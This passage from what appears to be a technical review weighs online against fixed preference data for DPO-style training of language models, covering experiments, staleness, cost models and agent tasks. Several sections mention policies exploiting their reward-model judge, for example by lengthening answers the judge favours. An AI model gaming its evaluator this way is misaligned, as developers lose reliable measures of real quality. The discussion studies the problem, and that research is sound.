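Two design details may make the offline results look worse than they should. In maths, the online and semi-online runs updated the reference model along with the generator, while the offline run kept it fixed, so these updates may explain some of the gain. Without them, the online runs' responses became extremely short and the policy got worse. In chat, the reference model stayed fixed in every run, but 1,500 steps of 32 prompts amount to 48 passes over the 1,000 requests. The offline run seems to have reused the same stored pairs in each pass, while the online run generated new ones, so repetition may explain part of the gap. Lanchantin and colleagues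 limited the damage from overfitting, though, by using separate prompts to choose each run's best checkpoint.

In the chat experiments, an interval of s = 100 steps was too unstable with the settings used. These included a β of 0.01, compared with 0.1 for maths, so the policy could move much further. A hundred steps also covers the chat prompts about three times, but only a small part of the maths problems. The safe interval therefore depends on the other training settings, and a team can't simply copy s from another project.

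Refreshing the data often didn't preserve skills that the prompts left out. Online training on chat alone lowered the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0. When Lanchantin and colleagues mixed maths problems and chat requests in every batch, the policy scored 57.3 on Math500 and 65.6 on AlpacaEval 2, judged by GPT-4o. These scores were about as good as or better than those from training on either alone.

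### A study in which live judging didn't help

The multilingual *CROCO* study from May 2026 found the opposite. Before training, Zhang and colleagues had EuroLLM-9B, a model for European languages, write 64 responses to each of 20,000 prompts. The prompts came from the open instruction data behind OLMo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. The researchers scored the responses with a reward model and paired the best response to each prompt with one that scored about two standard deviations below the average. They then ran one pass of ordinary DPO on these pairs.

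They then compared this with online DPO on Danish, using the same reward model. By step 200, the offline policy had gained about 0.6 points over the starting model's average, and it stayed there. The online policy stayed within 0.2 points of the starting model, and its scores were more erratic.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to judge exploitation. They say offline training avoids it by using the reward model only once, on responses that haven't adapted to it. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. Tracking the scores from the reward model and a second evaluator through the online run would be one test. If the reward model's score rose while the second evaluator's stayed flat, the explanation would look much stronger.

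Online DPO can work with a reward model separate from the policy, since the online chat runs used one, Athene-RM-8B, and improved greatly. The Danish comparison also changed both the timing and the number of responses to choose from, with the online policy having only 16 per prompt instead of 64. Zhang and colleagues call the result suggestive because it covers one language and one online method.

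The choice of tests may explain much of the disagreement. The Danish tests measure things like reading comprehension, grammar and knowledge of idioms, while AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure how much an evaluator likes the answer. Training with a reward model can make answers more appealing without making them more accurate, as the fall in Math500 scores after chat training shows. Lanchantin and colleagues' results are therefore more relevant to someone who wants better chat answers, while someone who mainly wants to preserve accuracy has more reason to be careful with live judging.

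*CROCO* also trained EuroLLM-9B on pairs of responses from aya-3B, a multilingual model a third of its size. EuroLLM-9B gained less from these than from its own responses. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the source of the responses matters and their quality does not, but the evidence is thin. Training on all seven languages together produced an average gain of about 0.4 points with EuroLLM-9B's own responses and 0.2 with aya-3B's, and Danish did better with aya-3B's. Since aya-3B is also the weaker model, the experiment can't separate the effect of a different author from the effect of worse answers.

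### Generating one batch and training offline

The *CROCO* recipe is a useful compromise for a small team:

1. Have the starting model write several responses to every stored prompt.
2. Score them with the judge and form one pair per prompt.
3. Read a sample of the pairs and have people check some of the labels.
4. Run ordinary DPO on the file.

This removes the initial shift and leaves only the gradual one. If the result is good but not good enough, the team can use the trained policy to generate the next batch and continue in rounds. The Math500 and AlpacaEval 2 results suggest that a single batch may produce from a quarter to more than half of the online gain. In the Llama-3 experiment by Kim and colleagues, three passes over one batch produced about 70% of the gain from three rounds of new pairs.

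A team can also keep most of its old pairs and add a few responses from the new model. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) tried this in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* with an 8-billion-parameter, pre-preference-training checkpoint of Tülu 3, another open model from the Allen Institute. They started with UltraFeedback pairs and made 10% or 20% of the data on-policy by using rejected responses that the model had written.

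| Chosen responses | On-policy share | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K (school maths) | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 0% | 34.5 | 80.8 | 58.6 |
| Better | 10% | 39.4 | 82.2 | 56.7 |
| Better | 20% | 39.2 | 81.9 | 56.4 |
| Weaker | 0% | 25.8 | 79.3 | 56.1 |
| Weaker | 10% | 27.7 | 80.0 | 56.2 |
| Weaker | 20% | 27.4 | 79.6 | 56.2 |

When the model's own responses made up 10% of the data, AlpacaEval 2 scores rose by nearly five points if the chosen responses were good, but only about two if they were weaker. With good chosen responses, raising the share to 20% brought no further gain. Pan and colleagues stopped at 20% because earlier work, including the Tülu 3 report, had linked heavy use of a model's own responses to unstable training. The maths and chat runs described above used only the model's own responses and remained stable with suitable settings, so 20% isn't a firm limit.

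Refreshing only the rejected responses throughout training is less useful than it sounds. Pan and colleagues prove that if the chosen responses stay fixed, the rejected ones come from the current policy and β is small, DPO amounts almost to supervised fine-tuning, which simply trains the model to reproduce the chosen responses. When β is small, every pair has a weight of about 0.5. The push against the rejected responses then averages out, because they are ordinary samples from the policy:

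Σ π(y|x) ∇ log π(y|x) = ∇ Σ π(y|x) = ∇ 1 = 0

Only the push towards the chosen responses and a weak penalty for leaving the reference model remain. The experimental results are consistent with this, as this version of online DPO did only slightly better than supervised fine-tuning on the same chosen responses. On UltraFeedback, their win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 37.6% and 35.8%. On a smaller dataset, they were 19.0% and 18.7%.

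The *CROCO* study cites this proof to support its online result, but the theorem doesn't apply there. The policy wrote both responses and the judge labeled one chosen and the other rejected, so the rejected response was no longer an ordinary sample from the policy. The chosen responses also changed throughout training, which the theorem doesn't allow.

### How much lag asynchronous training tolerates

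In a strictly online system, the trainer waits until the generator has finished the slowest response in the batch. If most responses take 500 tokens and one takes 8,000, many GPUs sit idle. Asynchronous systems, such as those by Noukhovitch and colleagues and several later groups, run generation and training at the same time, but each response then comes from a policy several updates old.

*Lag* is the number of updates between the policy that wrote a response and the policy that learns from it. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) divides lag into updates made while the response is being written and updates made while it waits in the queue. If there are three of the first kind and five of the second, the lag is eight, and a shorter queue would reduce only the five. The paper's maths experiments trained only on responses below a set lag, and raising that limit slowed learning early in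 training. Methods that score a whole group of responses add further lag because the first response has to wait for the last, as *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out for GRPO.

Lag in steps is a poor measure of how stale the data is by itself, because a policy with a higher learning rate moves further in each step. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, varied the learning rate and the interval between refreshes, s, mainly on Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. The highest stable learning rate was roughly proportional to 1/s. For example, if a run is just stable with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ at s = 16, it would need a learning rate of about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ at s = 64.

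Among the runs that collapsed, the number of steps before the collapse was roughly inversely proportional to the learning rate. Halving the learning rate can therefore double the time before a collapse without preventing it. A short trial in which the reward rises steadily doesn't prove that the settings are safe for a run ten times as long.

Whether the extra speed is worth the lag depends on the task. In *RLAX* (2025), which describes a system for training on Google's TPU chips, a looser limit on lag cut the average step time from 75 to 45 seconds. That is 80 steps an hour instead of 48, so the model improves faster under the looser limit if each step brings more than 60% as much improvement as before. This was the case in the main experiments, but the paper recommends a trial run for each new workload.

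Some training methods tolerate much more lag than others. GRPO and similar methods correct for old responses by weighting each one by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that generated it. With enough lag, a few responses get very large weights and dominate the update. The usual measure of this is the *effective sample size*, (Σw)² / Σw², where w is a response's weight. If 99 responses have a weight of 0.5 and one has a weight of 50, the batch of 100 has an effective sample size of about four. In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) lower the learning rate whenever the effective sample size falls, and they report stable training at a lag of 128 steps. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports that a method designed for old responses matched or beat GRPO on competition maths and coding.

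Most of these results concern GRPO-like methods and answers that a program can check. DPO doesn't use such weights, so it needn't fail in the same way, but its chat runs were still unstable at s = 100. Asynchronous training offers little to a team with one machine, because the same GPUs have to both generate answers and train the model.

### Signs that a refresh is due

The most direct sign of stale data is a large KL divergence between the current policy and the checkpoint that generated the pairs. That checkpoint may not be the reference model. In a third round, for instance, the second round's policy generated the pairs, but the reference model may still be the original starting model. The team can estimate the divergence from the current policy's responses to a few hundred prompts. It is near zero just after a refresh. At 15 nats, a typical response from the current policy is about three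 million times less likely under the checkpoint than under the current policy.

The log-probabilities under the two models should come from the same software. Generation programs and trainers round numbers differently, which can look like drift. In tests with a 32-billion-parameter model, *RLAX* found that the differences were much more erratic, with sharp spikes, when the system didn't correct for this. There is no accepted threshold for the divergence, but a team can note its value when progress stalls in one round and refresh the data slightly before it reaches that value in the next.

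Another sign that the data needs refreshing is a fall in the share of pairs that still affect training. Once a pair's margin exceeds about 2.2, its weight in the DPO gradient drops below 0.1. If 80% of the stored pairs have passed that point, further training on them changes little, even if the policy's own answers still have obvious faults. This count is valid only while the reference model stays the same, because replacing it with the current policy resets every margin to zero without making the responses any newer.

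For fresh responses, the equivalent measure is the share of prompts that produce a usable pair. In the maths runs by Lanchantin and colleagues, about half the prompts in a batch produced none, because the responses were all correct or all incorrect. The policy's choice of words also became much more predictable during online maths training, and a loss term added to keep it varied was hard to tune. If fresh responses rarely form a pair, refreshing more often won't help, and the team needs harder, easier or different prompts.

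The most important sign that the data needs refreshing is that the win rate on prompts outside the training set stops rising. People or a second evaluator should measure this win rate. Comparing the newest checkpoint directly with the previous one on 400 prompts gives a margin of error of about five percentage points, so a 52% win rate could mean slow progress or none.

A flat win rate can also come from a bad judge or exhausted prompts. To test whether the old responses are the cause, the team can copy the current checkpoint and train one copy on the old pairs and the other on fresh responses to the same prompts, for the same number of steps. If the copy trained on fresh responses wins 60% of 400 comparisons against the other, the old responses were limiting the policy. If it wins about half, generating a new batch is unlikely to be worthwhile until the team has checked the judge and the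 prompts.

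## What each route costs

Old preference pairs may limit a model's performance, but replacing them costs money. Most of the cost of a fixed dataset is human labels, which the team pays for once. Online generation replaces most of those labels with computation, which is far cheaper per pair but has to be paid for in every training run.

### A simple cost model

Suppose the team needs n preference pairs and plans R training runs, because it wants to try several values of β and the learning rate. Leaving out the training itself, the two routes cost:

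fixed data: setup + n × price of a label  
online generation: setup + R × n × (K × price of a response + J × price of a judge call)

K is the number of responses the policy writes per prompt, and J the number of judge calls needed to rank them.

The prices in this example are hypothetical. A rater who earns $30 an hour and labels 30 pairs an hour costs $1 per pair. For an online pair, the policy generates two responses of 500 tokens each, which costs $0.0005 in total at $0.50 per million tokens. A prompted judge then compares the responses twice, once in each order. Each call uses about 1,500 tokens of instructions, prompt and responses and costs $0.003 at $2 per million tokens. The online pair therefore costs $0.0065.

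Online generation also needs $5,000 of extra setup. Of this, $3,400 pays for engineering and $1,600 for four tests of the judge, each with 400 human comparisons. The routes cost the same when

n × 1 = 5,000 + n × 0.0065

which gives n ≈ 5,030. With fewer pairs, human labels are cheaper. The setup cost determines nearly all of this figure. Halving the price of a judge call lowers the break-even point by only about 15 pairs, while halving the setup cost lowers it to about 2,520.

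| Case | Cost of an online pair, per run | Runs | Break-even number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | $0.0065 | 1 | 5,030 |
| Ten tuning runs | $0.0065 | 10 | 5,350 |
| Ten runs, judge that reasons first | $0.0265 | 10 | 6,800 |
| People judge during every run | $1.0005 | 1 or more | Never |
| Free downloaded dataset | Any | 1 or more | Never |

Ten tuning runs hardly change the result, because each run costs very little. A judge that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning per call, at $10 per million tokens, makes a pair about four times as expensive. The extra cost may be worth it, since only reasoning models avoided over-optimization as judges in the experiments by Liu and colleagues.

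Reusing labels matters much more when people judge the responses during training. Each run's policy writes different responses, which need new labels, so ten runs of 5,000 pairs would cost about $50,000, compared with $5,000 for a fixed dataset used in all ten. Training a reward model on the first run's labels avoids most of the extra cost.

Expert labels raise the cost of both preference pairs and judge validation. If a specialist charges $120 an hour and compares ten pairs in that time, each label costs $12, and the break-even point would fall to about 420 pairs if setup costs stayed the same. But specialists also have to validate the judge, which raises the cost of the four tests from $1,600 to $19,200 and total setup to $22,600. The break-even point is then about 1,880 pairs.

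Online generation can't be cheaper than a free dataset, and the 5,000 pairs the team already owns are effectively free too, because that money is already spent. The extra quality from online generation has to justify its cost, compared with what else the money could buy. At these prices, one online run with 5,000 pairs costs $5,033, enough for about 5,000 new human labels written to this year's guidelines.

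Downloaded data still needs checking. *LIONs* trained Gemma-2B on up to 10,000 pairs from each of 12 public datasets, compared the resulting models on a chat benchmark and kept the best six. A team doing the same would pay for 12 small training runs and the evaluation.

A fixed dataset saves money across tuning runs of one model, but a working online system can cost less over several years if each new model makes the old pairs stale. A team that trains one model a year for three years and buys 5,000 new labels each time would pay $15,000. The online route would cost $9,175, made up of $5,000 for setup, $1,600 to retest the judge for each of the two later models, and a total of $975 for ten runs on each of the three models.

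### What the computation costs

In *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, Zhang and colleagues counted the arithmetic operations in online DPO. Training Llama-3-8B for three rounds, with new responses to every prompt each round, took 19.8 EFLOPs (1 EFLOP is 10¹⁸ operations). Another method, which generated and scored all the same responses but trained on only 30% of the resulting pairs, took 10.9 EFLOPs.

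The difference, 8.9 EFLOPs, is roughly the compute needed to train on the other 70% of pairs. Training on all of them would take about 12.7 EFLOPs, so writing and scoring account for the remaining 7.1, or 36% of the total. The same calculation gives 41% for a model with 4 billion parameters and 45% for one with 1.7 billion.

Generation takes a larger share of the time than of the operations, because a model generates tokens one at a time, which keeps a GPU less busy than training does. Each A800 GPU in this experiment can do at most about 312 trillion operations a second. If training reached 40% of that speed and generation 10%, training would take 28 GPU-hours and generation 63, or 69% of the total. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, the run would cost about $180.

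Training on fixed data is also cheap. In *LIONs*, a DPO run on Llama-3-8B took 11.4 hours on four A100 GPUs, about $90 at the same price. The same run took 15.7 hours before the researchers removed the padding tokens that make all responses in a batch equally long. For models of this size and ordinary chat responses, computation costs little compared with human labels or an engineer's time.

The simplest way to reduce the compute used for generation is to generate fewer responses per prompt. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained on maths with GRPO, raising the number of responses per prompt from four to eight increased accuracy on Math500 from 55.7% to 58.1%. With 12 responses it was 57.6%, so the last four brought no measurable benefit. They also found that DPO on every possible pairing of a correct response with an incorrect one did no better than DPO on one random pair per prompt.

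A team can also write responses to fewer prompts. Zhang and colleagues grouped similar prompts and had the policy answer a few from each group. They then took more prompts from groups where the policy gave the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one, and occasionally from groups they had rarely sampled.

| Prompts used in each round | EFLOPs | Average on knowledge, maths and coding tests | Average on open-ended tasks |
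|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 36.7 | – |
| Random 30% | 5.8 | 39.3 | 57.2 |
| Selected 30% | 6.0 | 42.8 | 61.9 |
| All | 19.8 | 42.4 | 62.0 |

The selected prompts gave the same quality as the full set with less than a third of the computation. This is much better than the result Oh and colleagues got when they selected pairs by the policy's own uncertainty. However, the selection score adds up log-probabilities over whole responses, so a pair with a long chosen response and a short rejected one scores highly whatever its quality. Longer answers might explain some of the gain on open-ended tasks, though probably not the gain on tests with objective answers.

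A run this size might cost $180, so the selection would save about $125, which is less than a day of an engineer's pay. It becomes worthwhile with larger models, longer responses or many repeated runs.

### How many fixed pairs an online pair replaces

The cost model assumes that 5,000 online pairs are as useful as 5,000 fixed ones. They may be more useful, because they contain the current policy's own mistakes. But online runs often use far more pairs. For example, the 256,000 labelled samples in the experiment by Guo and colleagues would cost about $1,660 per run at the prices above. With setup, the total would be about $6,660, which is more than the cost of 5,000 human labels.

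*LIONs* gives the most direct estimate of the exchange rate, although it dates from 2024 and used a small model. It first trained Gemma-2B with DPO on fixed pairs from a mixture of public datasets. The online runs started from the model trained on 10,000 of these pairs, which wrote five responses to each new prompt, and PairRM chose the best and the worst. This was done in one batch, so the paper tested a single refresh rather than fully online training.

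| Training | Fixed pairs | New pairs | Arena-Hard variant | Knowledge and reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 0 | 8.8 | 54.67 |
| Fixed data | 10,000 | 0 | 12.7 | 55.31 |
| Fixed data | 100,000 | 0 | 14.9 | 55.96 |
| Fixed data, then new responses | 10,000 | 1,000 | 12.7 | 55.32 |
| Fixed data, then new responses | 10,000 | 5,000 | 13.4 | 55.31 |
| Fixed data, then new responses | 10,000 | 10,000 | 14.6 | 55.32 |

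The Arena-Hard variant measures how often GPT-4o chose the model's answers over those of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Adding 10,000 new online pairs raised this score about as much as adding another 90,000 fixed pairs. For several reasons, this result does not show that one online pair is worth nine or ten fixed ones.

The model with 10,000 online pairs had already trained on 10,000 fixed ones, so the totals are 20,000 and 100,000 pairs. The experiment lacks a run with 20,000 fixed pairs, which would show how much of the improvement came from training on more data. All the new responses answered UltraFeedback prompts, which are general requests to an assistant, while about 28% of the fixed mixture consisted of Reddit summaries. The extra assistant prompts alone might have helped on a chat benchmark.

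PairRM was also trained on earlier comparisons of responses, which the count of 10,000 excludes. A team that can download a suitable judge gets the information from such comparisons for free, but one that has to train its own must pay for the labels.

The differences are also small for a test of 500 prompts. At a win rate near 15%, the margin of error is about three percentage points. Comparing two models on the same prompts is somewhat more precise, but a gap of 1.9 points could still be partly luck. The steady rise in win rate from 1,000 to 10,000 new pairs makes a real effect more likely.

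The new responses did not change scores on knowledge and reasoning tests, as one would expect, because they contain no new facts. The larger fixed dataset raised those scores by 0.65 points.

Larger sets of fixed pairs also need more training before they help. In a separate set of *LIONs* runs, training on 100,000 pairs gave a score of 11.1 on the chat benchmark after 6 EFLOPs and 14.8 after 31. Training on 10,000 pairs gave 13.2 after 18 EFLOPs. A team that buys ten times as much data but trains with the same amount of compute may therefore see little benefit.

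Tuning takes less compute with fixed data. The best β was roughly the same for small and large datasets, so the team can look for it with 10,000 pairs and then do one full run. With only 1,000 pairs, the differences between settings were too small to help choose β.

### Long agent tasks

An ordinary chat response costs a fraction of a cent. A *deep research agent*, which answers a question by searching the web and reading pages over many steps, can take minutes and make dozens of paid calls in a single attempt, so generating the attempts once and reusing them becomes much more attractive.

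In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) took this approach with Qwen3-8B. They first fine-tuned it on 33,000 successful attempts by larger models. The fine-tuned model then made several attempts at each task, and a language model scored them for logic, accuracy and overall quality. The researchers paired the best two attempts with the worst two, which gave up to four preference pairs per task and about 21,000 in all. One DPO run on these pairs produced OffSeeker.

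In OffSeeker, the model being trained, or at least its starting version, wrote both responses in every pair. The results are therefore evidence for generating one batch in advance, but they don't show how well a downloaded dataset of other models' responses would have worked.

| Benchmark | After fine-tuning | After DPO (OffSeeker) | WebExplorer-8B, trained with online reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
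| GAIA (tasks for a general assistant) | 47.6 | 51.5 | 47.6 |
| BrowseComp (facts that are hard to find) | 10.6 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
| BrowseComp-ZH (the same in Chinese) | 24.2 | 26.6 | 31.8 |
| HLE (expert academic questions) | 11.7 | 13.8 | 12.4 |
| XBench-DeepSearch (web research) | 48.0 | 49.0 | 53.0 |
| WebWalkerQA (finding answers within websites) | 60.0 | 61.7 | 58.0 |

OffSeeker and WebExplorer-8B each outscored the other on three benchmarks. OffSeeker slightly outscored the larger WebSailor-32B on both versions of BrowseComp but scored lower on GAIA and XBench-DeepSearch.

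These results show that a model trained without online generation can compete with some that used it. They don't rule out a benefit from online training, because the systems also differ in their tasks and fine-tuning data. OffSeeker matched WebExplorer-8B on GAIA before DPO, so good fine-tuning data explains much of its performance.

Comparing models before and after online training is more informative, and Zhou and colleagues report two such cases. WebSailor-v2, with 30 billion parameters, gained 7 to 16 points on four benchmarks. DeepDive-9B gained 3 points on one, less than 1 on another, and lost slightly on a third. By comparison, OffSeeker's DPO stage added 1 to 4 points. Online training can evidently bring much larger gains than one batch of pairs, but not reliably.

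Zhou and colleagues measured search costs of about $350 in a GRPO trial with 51,200 attempts (50 steps, 128 tasks per step and eight attempts per task). For longer runs by other groups, they estimate search costs of over $2,918 for WebExplorer and over $4,300 for DeepDive, assuming 15 searches per attempt.

The GPUs probably cost more than the searches. Each step took 20 to 30 minutes on 64 Nvidia H20 GPUs, so the trial used 1,070 to 1,600 GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, that is $2,100 to $3,200. Including the searches, one attempt cost roughly 5 to 7 cents, and ten such trials would cost $25,000 to $36,000.

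The paper gives OffSeeker's search cost as $0, but this covers only training. Four attempts yield at most four pairs, so 21,000 pairs required at least 21,000 attempts. At 15 searches per attempt and $1 per 1,000 searches, building the preference dataset would have cost at least $315, almost as much as the online trial's searches. The main saving comes in the second run, when the team can reuse the same pairs without searching again.

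### Waiting, memory and debugging

Three raters who each compare 30 pairs an hour need about 56 hours for 5,000 pairs, or just over nine six-hour working days. With a fixed dataset, this only delays the start of training. If the raters label each batch during training, the GPUs sit idle while they work. Reserving eight GPUs around the clock for those nine days would cost about $3,560 at $2 per GPU-hour, nearly as much as the labels. Working in rounds avoids this expense because the team can release the GPUs while the raters work.

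A local judge also takes up GPU memory. At two bytes per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter reward model needs 16 GB for its weights and a 70-billion-parameter one needs 140 GB, more than one 80 GB GPU can hold. Running the judge separately from training, as Lanchantin and colleagues did, keeps it from using memory the policy needs. An API judge uses no local GPU memory, but training stops if the service becomes unavailable.

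The responses in fixed pairs never change, so the team can compute their log-probabilities under the reference model once, save them and remove the reference model from memory. With online generation, the reference model has to process every new response.

Debugging time is harder to predict. Lanchantin and colleagues often saw DPO training suddenly diverge, and found that raising epsilon, a small constant in the Adam optimiser, helped. Adam divides each update by the recent size of the gradient plus epsilon, so when the gradient is near zero and epsilon is tiny, the update can stay large even though it is mostly noise. They used an epsilon of 10⁻⁴ for maths and 10⁻⁸ for chat. The larger value slows convergence, though a higher learning rate can make up for that.

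In the chat runs, responses grew longer because the reward model favoured length. The researchers adjusted the reward to account for length when they chose the best checkpoint, which takes fewer resources than training a new judge. But a team that notices such a problem late may have to repeat the run and regenerate all the responses.

When agents use live services, a large batch of attempts can also exceed a search provider's rate limit. In the GRPO trial, Zhou and colleagues counted any attempt that took more than ten minutes as a failure, so a slow website could make a good search strategy look bad and teach the policy to avoid that strategy.

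### Reproducibility and licences

With a fixed dataset, a team can change one setting, train again on the same pairs and attribute the difference to that setting, apart from some random variation. In online training, the new setting changes the policy, which then writes different responses and receives different labels. The comparison is still a fair test of the whole procedure, but it takes more runs to tell a real improvement from chance. An API provider may also update or withdraw the judge, and web pages change between agent runs.

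Saving every prompt, response, score and judge version solves part of this problem. Five thousand pairs of 500-token responses take up about 20 MB. The team can inspect the log for errors, replay it in the original order, or use it as a fixed dataset for another run. However, the later responses may be a poor fit for a new policy, as Tang and colleagues found when they shuffled their data.

Licences can affect both routes. A commercial provider's terms may restrict using its model's output to train other models, and a verdict or score may count as output. The team should check the terms before generating any labels, because removing the labels' influence afterwards could mean retraining the model. An open-weight judge also has a licence, which may limit commercial use.

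Downloading a dataset doesn't necessarily avoid the issue. In the mixture used for *LIONs*, people had labelled about two thirds of the pairs, and GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo had labelled the rest. A dataset's licence may not settle whether its makers had the right to grant it. Recording the source of every label lets the team remove the affected pairs and retrain if it later learns that it can't use them.

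## When fixed data from other models works better

The team can reuse its old pairs for free. In some experiments, a policy also performed better when trained on pairs written by other models than when trained on its own responses.

### What other models' responses add

Online generation can only reward answers that the policy writes. If a small model answers every refund request in one short sentence, fixed data from larger models can give it examples that explain the deadline and offer an exchange. Fixed data should therefore help most when the policy is weak or its samples are all alike.

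Pan and colleagues derive a formula that shows how far this can go. Suppose the chosen and rejected responses come independently from two distributions, π_w and π_l. The policy that minimises the DPO loss then gives each response a probability proportional to

π₀(y|x) × [π_w(y|x) / π_l(y|x)]^(1/β)

Suppose 60% of the chosen responses offer an exchange, compared with 40% of the rejected ones. With β at 0.1, the exponent is 10, so responses with an offer are weighted by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and those without one by about 0.017. If the reference model offers an exchange once in 1,000 answers, the trained policy does so 77% of the time. If the reference model offers one only once in a million answers, the share rises to just 0.3%. Fixed data can therefore promote a behaviour that four or 16 samples would usually miss, but a behaviour that is nearly impossible for the policy at the start stays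 rare even after perfect training.

### Three models and one judge

The clearest comparison is in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, by Sun, Li and colleagues. They trained three models on UltraFeedback prompts, using either the dataset's stored responses or two responses from the policy itself. PairRM labelled both kinds of data, so a difference in judges doesn't explain the result. They then ran a second round from each trained model. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with the change from the previous round in brackets.

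| Training | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 (2.7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.59 | 8.12 | 5.81 |
| Fixed | 27.73 (+3.14) | 20.77 (+12.65) | 5.97 (+0.16) |
| Own | 34.04 (+9.45) | 13.70 (+5.58) | 4.21 (−1.60) |
| Fixed, then fixed | 27.83 (+0.10) | 23.77 (+3.00) | 6.44 (+0.47) |
| Fixed, then own | 40.57 (+12.84) | 33.28 (+12.51) | 4.92 (−1.05) |
| Own, then fixed | 36.36 (+2.32) | 22.22 (+8.52) | 5.73 (+1.52) |
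| Own, then own | 44.52 (+10.48) | 19.16 (+5.46) | 5.55 (+1.34) |

Llama-3 had already been through preference training, and its own responses were better training data than the fixed pairs in every round. Zephyr and Phi-2 had only learned to imitate example conversations. In the first round, Zephyr gained more than twice as much from the fixed pairs as from its own. After that, it gained four times as much from its own responses as from more fixed pairs.

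The order of training made a large difference. Zephyr ended 14 points higher when it trained on fixed data first than when it trained on two rounds of its own responses. Llama-3 ended four points lower when it started with fixed data.

Phi-2's results are weak evidence for either kind of data. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, so a win rate of 5% has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, and none of Phi-2's results is far outside that margin. The safest reading is that neither kind of data improved Phi-2 much.

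Zephyr's answers also became much longer, averaging 824 characters before training, 1,903 after a round on fixed data and 1,278 after a round on its own data. The win rate adjusts for length, but the difference fits the mechanism above, since a model that writes only brief answers can't produce a thorough one to learn from.

The design may have put the policy's own responses at a disadvantage. Two samples at a temperature of 0.7 are often nearly the same, and choosing the best and worst of four or five would have given clearer pairs. PairRM also has only 0.4 billion parameters, and a better judge might have narrowed Zephyr's gap. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes a weak judge that had trouble ranking a policy's new responses because they differed from those it was trained on.

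### The two-stage account

Sun and colleagues explain the reversal by dividing training into two stages. In the *preference injection* stage, the model's outputs do not yet match the judge's preferences well, and training on varied responses helps most. Once the model writes reasonable answers, it is in the *preference fine-tuning* stage, where the quality of the training responses matters most.

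In a test of this, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote a third set of preference pairs for Zephyr. An evaluator preferred Llama-3's answers to UltraFeedback's chosen ones 58.84% of the time, but the two answers in each Llama-3 pair were more alike.

| Who wrote the pairs | Zephyr's gain from its starting point | Zephyr's gain after one round of fixed data |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback's models | 12.65 | 3.00 |
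| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 5.41 | 8.55 |
| Zephyr | 5.58 | 12.51 |

Training on Llama-3's better answers helped the untrained Zephyr less than training on UltraFeedback's varied ones, but helped the trained Zephyr more, as the account predicts. But "variety" here means the difference in log-probability between the chosen and rejected response. UltraFeedback's pairs usually compare responses from two different models, so the responses probably also differ more in quality. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the untrained Zephyr benefited from variety or just from a clearer difference in quality.

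Answer quality doesn't fully explain the later-stage results either. After its first round, Zephyr's win rate was 20.77%, still below Llama-3's 24.59%, yet it improved more when trained on its own answers than on Llama-3's. Once a policy writes reasonable answers, it seems to benefit from training on its own mistakes, even if another model could write better answers.

### A test for choosing between them

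Sun and colleagues turn the account into a test that a team can run before training:

1. Take prompts from the fixed dataset, each with its two stored responses. They used 2,000.
2. Have the current policy write two responses to each prompt.
3. Have the judge compare each new response with each stored one, which makes four comparisons per prompt.
4. Compute the share of comparisons that the policy's responses win.
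5. If the share is above 0.5, train on the policy's own responses. If it is below 0.5, train on the fixed pairs.

(The caption of the paper's results gives the opposite share, but the reported scores fit the algorithm only when they count the policy's wins.)

The test compares each data source with an imaginary ideal writer, whose log-probabilities for two responses differ by exactly as much as the judge's preference implies. The better source is the one that ranks responses more like this writer. Sun and colleagues assume that each source gives its own responses a higher probability than it gives the other's. The policy then agrees with the judge whenever the judge prefers the policy's response, so its rate of agreement is its win rate against the stored responses. The assumption held for their policies in 84% to 97% of comparisons, but they couldn't check it for the stored responses, which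 have no single source model.

Running the test takes about 3% as much compute as one pass of DPO over the dataset. Across five models, including Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, it picked the better data at 14 of 15 starting points. Many of the differences were tiny, though, which makes that record less impressive. Only six were larger than three points, and the test got five of those right.

The wrong recommendation was for Zephyr after a round of training on its own responses. Its score of 0.58 favored using its own responses again, but they brought a gain of only 5.46 points, compared with 8.52 from fixed data. When GPT-4 Turbo compared Zephyr's responses with the stored chosen ones, Zephyr's won only 46% of the time, so the recommendation depended partly on the judge and the choice of stored responses.

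The test also pointed to the wrong data when the training loss was changed to SLiC. After a round of training on fixed data, Llama-3 scored 0.66, which favored training on the model's own responses next. Doing so cut its win rate from 28.9% to 12.7%.

The test also compares only answer quality. Zephyr's starting model would presumably have lost to Llama-3's answers, so the test would have favored Llama-3's pairs, but those worked no better than Zephyr's own.

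The test is a useful first check for the team when the result is far from 50%. If the team's new model wins 75% of comparisons with last year's responses, it probably has little left to learn from the old pairs about writing answers. If it wins 30%, the old pairs are worth training on first. A result near 50% shouldn't settle the choice, because with 200 prompts the margin of error can be as high as seven points, since four comparisons on the same prompt aren't independent.

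### Maths, coding and open-ended requests

The best source of responses may also depend on the task. In *SIMPLEMIX*, Li and Khashabi (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on either UltraFeedback's stored responses or responses from the starting model. A 27-billion-parameter reward model labelled both sets. They then sorted AlpacaEval 2's prompts by type.

| Type of request | Win rate with own pairs minus win rate with fixed pairs |
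|---|---|
| Coding | +7.02 |
| Maths | +5.72 |
| Creative writing | −2.85 |
| Personal recommendations | −3.29 |

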